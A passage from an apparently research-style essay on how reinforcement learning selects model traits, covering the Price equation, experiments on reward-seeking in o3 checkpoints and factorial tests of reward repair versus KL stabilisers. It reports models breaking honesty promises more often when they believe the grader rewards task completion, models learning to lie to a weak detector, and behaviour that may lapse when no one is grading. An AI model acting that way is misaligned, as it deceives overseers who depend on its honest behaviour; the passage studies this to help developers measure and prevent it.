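where $p$ is the share of attempts that show the trait and $g$ is how much more they earn on average. In the example, $g$ is 0.25. With the same advantage but a starting share of 2%, the trait would rise by only about 0.65 percentage points instead of 5. If no attempt shows the trait, selection can't change it at all, which puts Turner's argument in exact form.

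Credit is also hard to divide because the formula multiplies the two factors. The reward largely determines $g$, while the start and the amount of exploration determine $p$, and setting either factor to zero stops selection. The result can't be split into a percentage for each factor, just as a rectangle's area can't be split into a part due to its width and a part due to its height.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the selection term on a language model trained with GRPO on school mathematics. The traits were internal features of the model, which the researchers identified with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into separate components. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so the same text always had the same trait score. Any change in the average score therefore had to come from selection.

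The study tracked three features across three random seeds. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated which way it would move, but not how far or by what path. The model kept improving at mathematics after the features levelled off. The correlation result is encouraging for prediction, but it covers only three features in one kind of task, and none of them measured behaviour at an oversight boundary.

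Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same question more broadly. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. They aim to replace arguments about which traits training will favour with measurements, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait.

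Such measurements could make the behavioral selection model much easier to test. However, the Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any reweighting of attempts, whatever the cause. A positive covariance shows that attempts with more of a trait tended to earn more reward, but a developer needs an experiment to learn whether changing the reward or the stabiliser would break that association.

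### Does reinforcement learning make a model care about its grader?

Even behaviour that the reward clearly caused can be fragile. A model might stay within a limit because it has learned to respect the limit, or because it believes its grader rewards staying within it. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. During training, a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards can behave exactly like one that does what its developers want.

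To test whether the model was reward-seeking, the researchers changed its beliefs by training two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. If the difference in the copies' behaviour matches the difference in the grader's supposed preference, the model is reward-seeking.

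The documents had to describe both parties because of a problem in earlier tests. A model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like the same things, and change its behaviour to please users. Before using the method on o3, the researchers checked it on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

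They then applied it to two checkpoints from a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It did so at these rates:

| Belief about what the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

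The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and far less honest otherwise, so the gap between the two cases grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A developer who tested only the first case would have seen an improvement. In coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preferences in programming style also grew over the run, on average, while comparisons between other authorities changed little. This makes it less likely that the later model followed all documents more closely.

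The exact size of the effect is uncertain. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because they made honesty in general more salient to the model. The findings also apply only to the kinds of tasks tested. A model's behaviour may depend on graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. It doesn't contradict the o3 result, because the models and their training differed in many ways.

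One possible explanation is the variety of tasks in training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, in which the agent reasons about reward, with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. Reward-seeking can help in every task, so the more diverse the training, the more likely it is to take over, even when it starts out rare. In the model, multiplying the diversity by a roughly fixed factor offsets each tenfold reduction in the starting probability. If Olmo's training was less diverse than o3's, the toy model could account for both findings. Repeating the test on copies of Olmo trained on increasingly varied tasks would check this directly.

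Neither study varied a stabiliser, so neither can show whether a KL penalty or trust region affects reward-seeking. The studies do affect what it means to credit the objective. If an agent respects a review threshold because it seeks reward, that behaviour can be credited to the objective, but the agent may stop when it concludes that nobody is grading it.

### Testing the reward and the stabiliser separately

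A developer can find out how much each contributes by training four agents instead of two. The agents should differ only in whether the reward has been repaired and whether the stabiliser is on. In an invented example, the share of episodes in which each agent crosses a boundary is:

| | No stabiliser | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 60% | 8% |
| Repaired reward | 5% | 4% |

Together, the two changes reduce crossings by 56 percentage points, but the share credited to the reward repair depends on which change the developer makes first. If the developer repairs the reward first, crossings fall by 55 points, and adding the stabiliser reduces them by 1 more. If the developer adds the stabiliser first, crossings fall by 52 points, and repairing the reward reduces them by another 4.

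Averaging over the two orders credits 29.5 points to the reward and 26.5 to the stabiliser. This average, known as the Shapley value, treats both fairly but obscures the most useful fact in the table, that either change alone achieves nearly all of the improvement. The credit would be the same if the flawed reward led to 60% without the stabiliser and 33.5% with it, and the repaired reward to 30.5% and 4%, but the developer would then need both changes. Reporting all four rates distinguishes the two cases.

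The four agents must be comparable. If the repaired reward runs from 0 to 1 where the flawed one ran from 0 to 2, the same KL weight is twice as strong relative to the reward, and the developer has unintentionally changed the stabiliser. Details such as reward clipping, which Engstrom and colleagues found in standard PPO code, can have a similar effect. The agents should also be about equally good at the task, since an agent that attempts less has fewer chances to cross an oversight boundary.

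Four rates measured at one moment can't show whether the stabiliser prevents crossings or postpones them. More training runs can help. Each column below gives a possible reason for a low crossing rate, and what should then happen:

| Test | The reward disfavours crossing | The stabiliser changes the best policy | The stabiliser only delays crossing | Training settled early by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
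| Train much longer | stays low | stays low | rises | usually stays low |
| Remove the stabiliser and continue | stays low | rises | rises | may stay low |
| Change the random seed | low in every run | low in every run | low if stopped early | differs between runs |
| Start from an agent that crosses | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |

A large KL penalty belongs in the second column. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the penalty's weight largely determined whether models learned to lie to a weak detector. The reference policy has to stay the same in the last test, because replacing it along with the starting policy would change the penalty's effect.

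Real results will be less clear-cut than this. An agent that initially crosses the boundary in every episode may never produce a safe attempt for training to reinforce, so its crossing rate can stay high even under a repaired reward. To avoid this, the developer can start from an agent that crosses in most but not all episodes. A stabiliser can also both delay crossing and lead the agent to a different one of several equally good policies.

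Changing the seed matters because an average can hide large differences between runs. In the invented example, the 8% rate for the flawed reward with the stabiliser could come from five runs with rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 1% and 39%. Four of the five agents would look safe, so a developer who trained only one would have an 80% chance of concluding that the stabiliser had practically solved the problem.

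### How much can a clean test show?

If an agent never crosses the oversight boundary in 300 independent episodes, its true crossing rate could still be close to 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no crossings is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 episodes without a crossing. At a rate of 1%, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day crosses the boundary about 100 times daily.

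Smaller differences take more episodes to detect. A developer would need roughly 6,700 episodes from each agent to distinguish reliably between the 5% and 4% in the invented example. With 300 each, the expected counts are 15 and 12, and chance could easily reverse that order. The experiment can therefore show that the stabiliser has a large effect under the flawed reward with far fewer episodes than it needs to show whether the stabiliser has any effect under the repaired one.

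Running more episodes with a single agent also doesn't show whether the next training run will produce a safe one. The sample size for a claim about the recipe is the number of training runs. If ten runs with different seeds all produce safe agents, up to about 26% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one, at the same level of confidence. This is a strong reason to test every finished agent, even when the recipe has a good record.

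### What happens to a safety claim when the recipe changes?

Developers often change training recipes. Some open recipes, for example, have dropped the KL penalty. Whether an earlier safety claim still holds after such a change depends on what made the old agent safe.

If the reward was responsible for the safe behaviour, that behaviour should persist with a new optimizer or a longer run. The developer has to check it again after any change to the reward, the grader or the monitor. A stronger optimizer can also find a flaw in the reward that the old one missed, so tests of the reward should include more optimisation than the developer plans to use. If the model may be reward-seeking, the developer also needs to test how it behaves when given evidence that the grader rewards something else or is absent.

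If the training dynamics produced the safe behaviour, a claim that the agent is safe covers only the training recipe that was tested, including the starting model, the stabilisers and their weights, the noise schedule and the length of training. A developer who doubles the length of training therefore needs to test the resulting agent, even if the reward is exactly the same.

The hardest case is when either safeguard is nearly enough on its own, as in the invented example. Suppose an agent with both safeguards crosses the oversight boundary in 4% of episodes. One team removes the stabiliser to speed up learning and measures a rise to 5%. Another team starts from the same original recipe, goes back to the old reward because it takes less compute, and measures 8%. Each team could reasonably call its change acceptable, but when the developer merges the two changes, the agent crosses in 60% of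 episodes.
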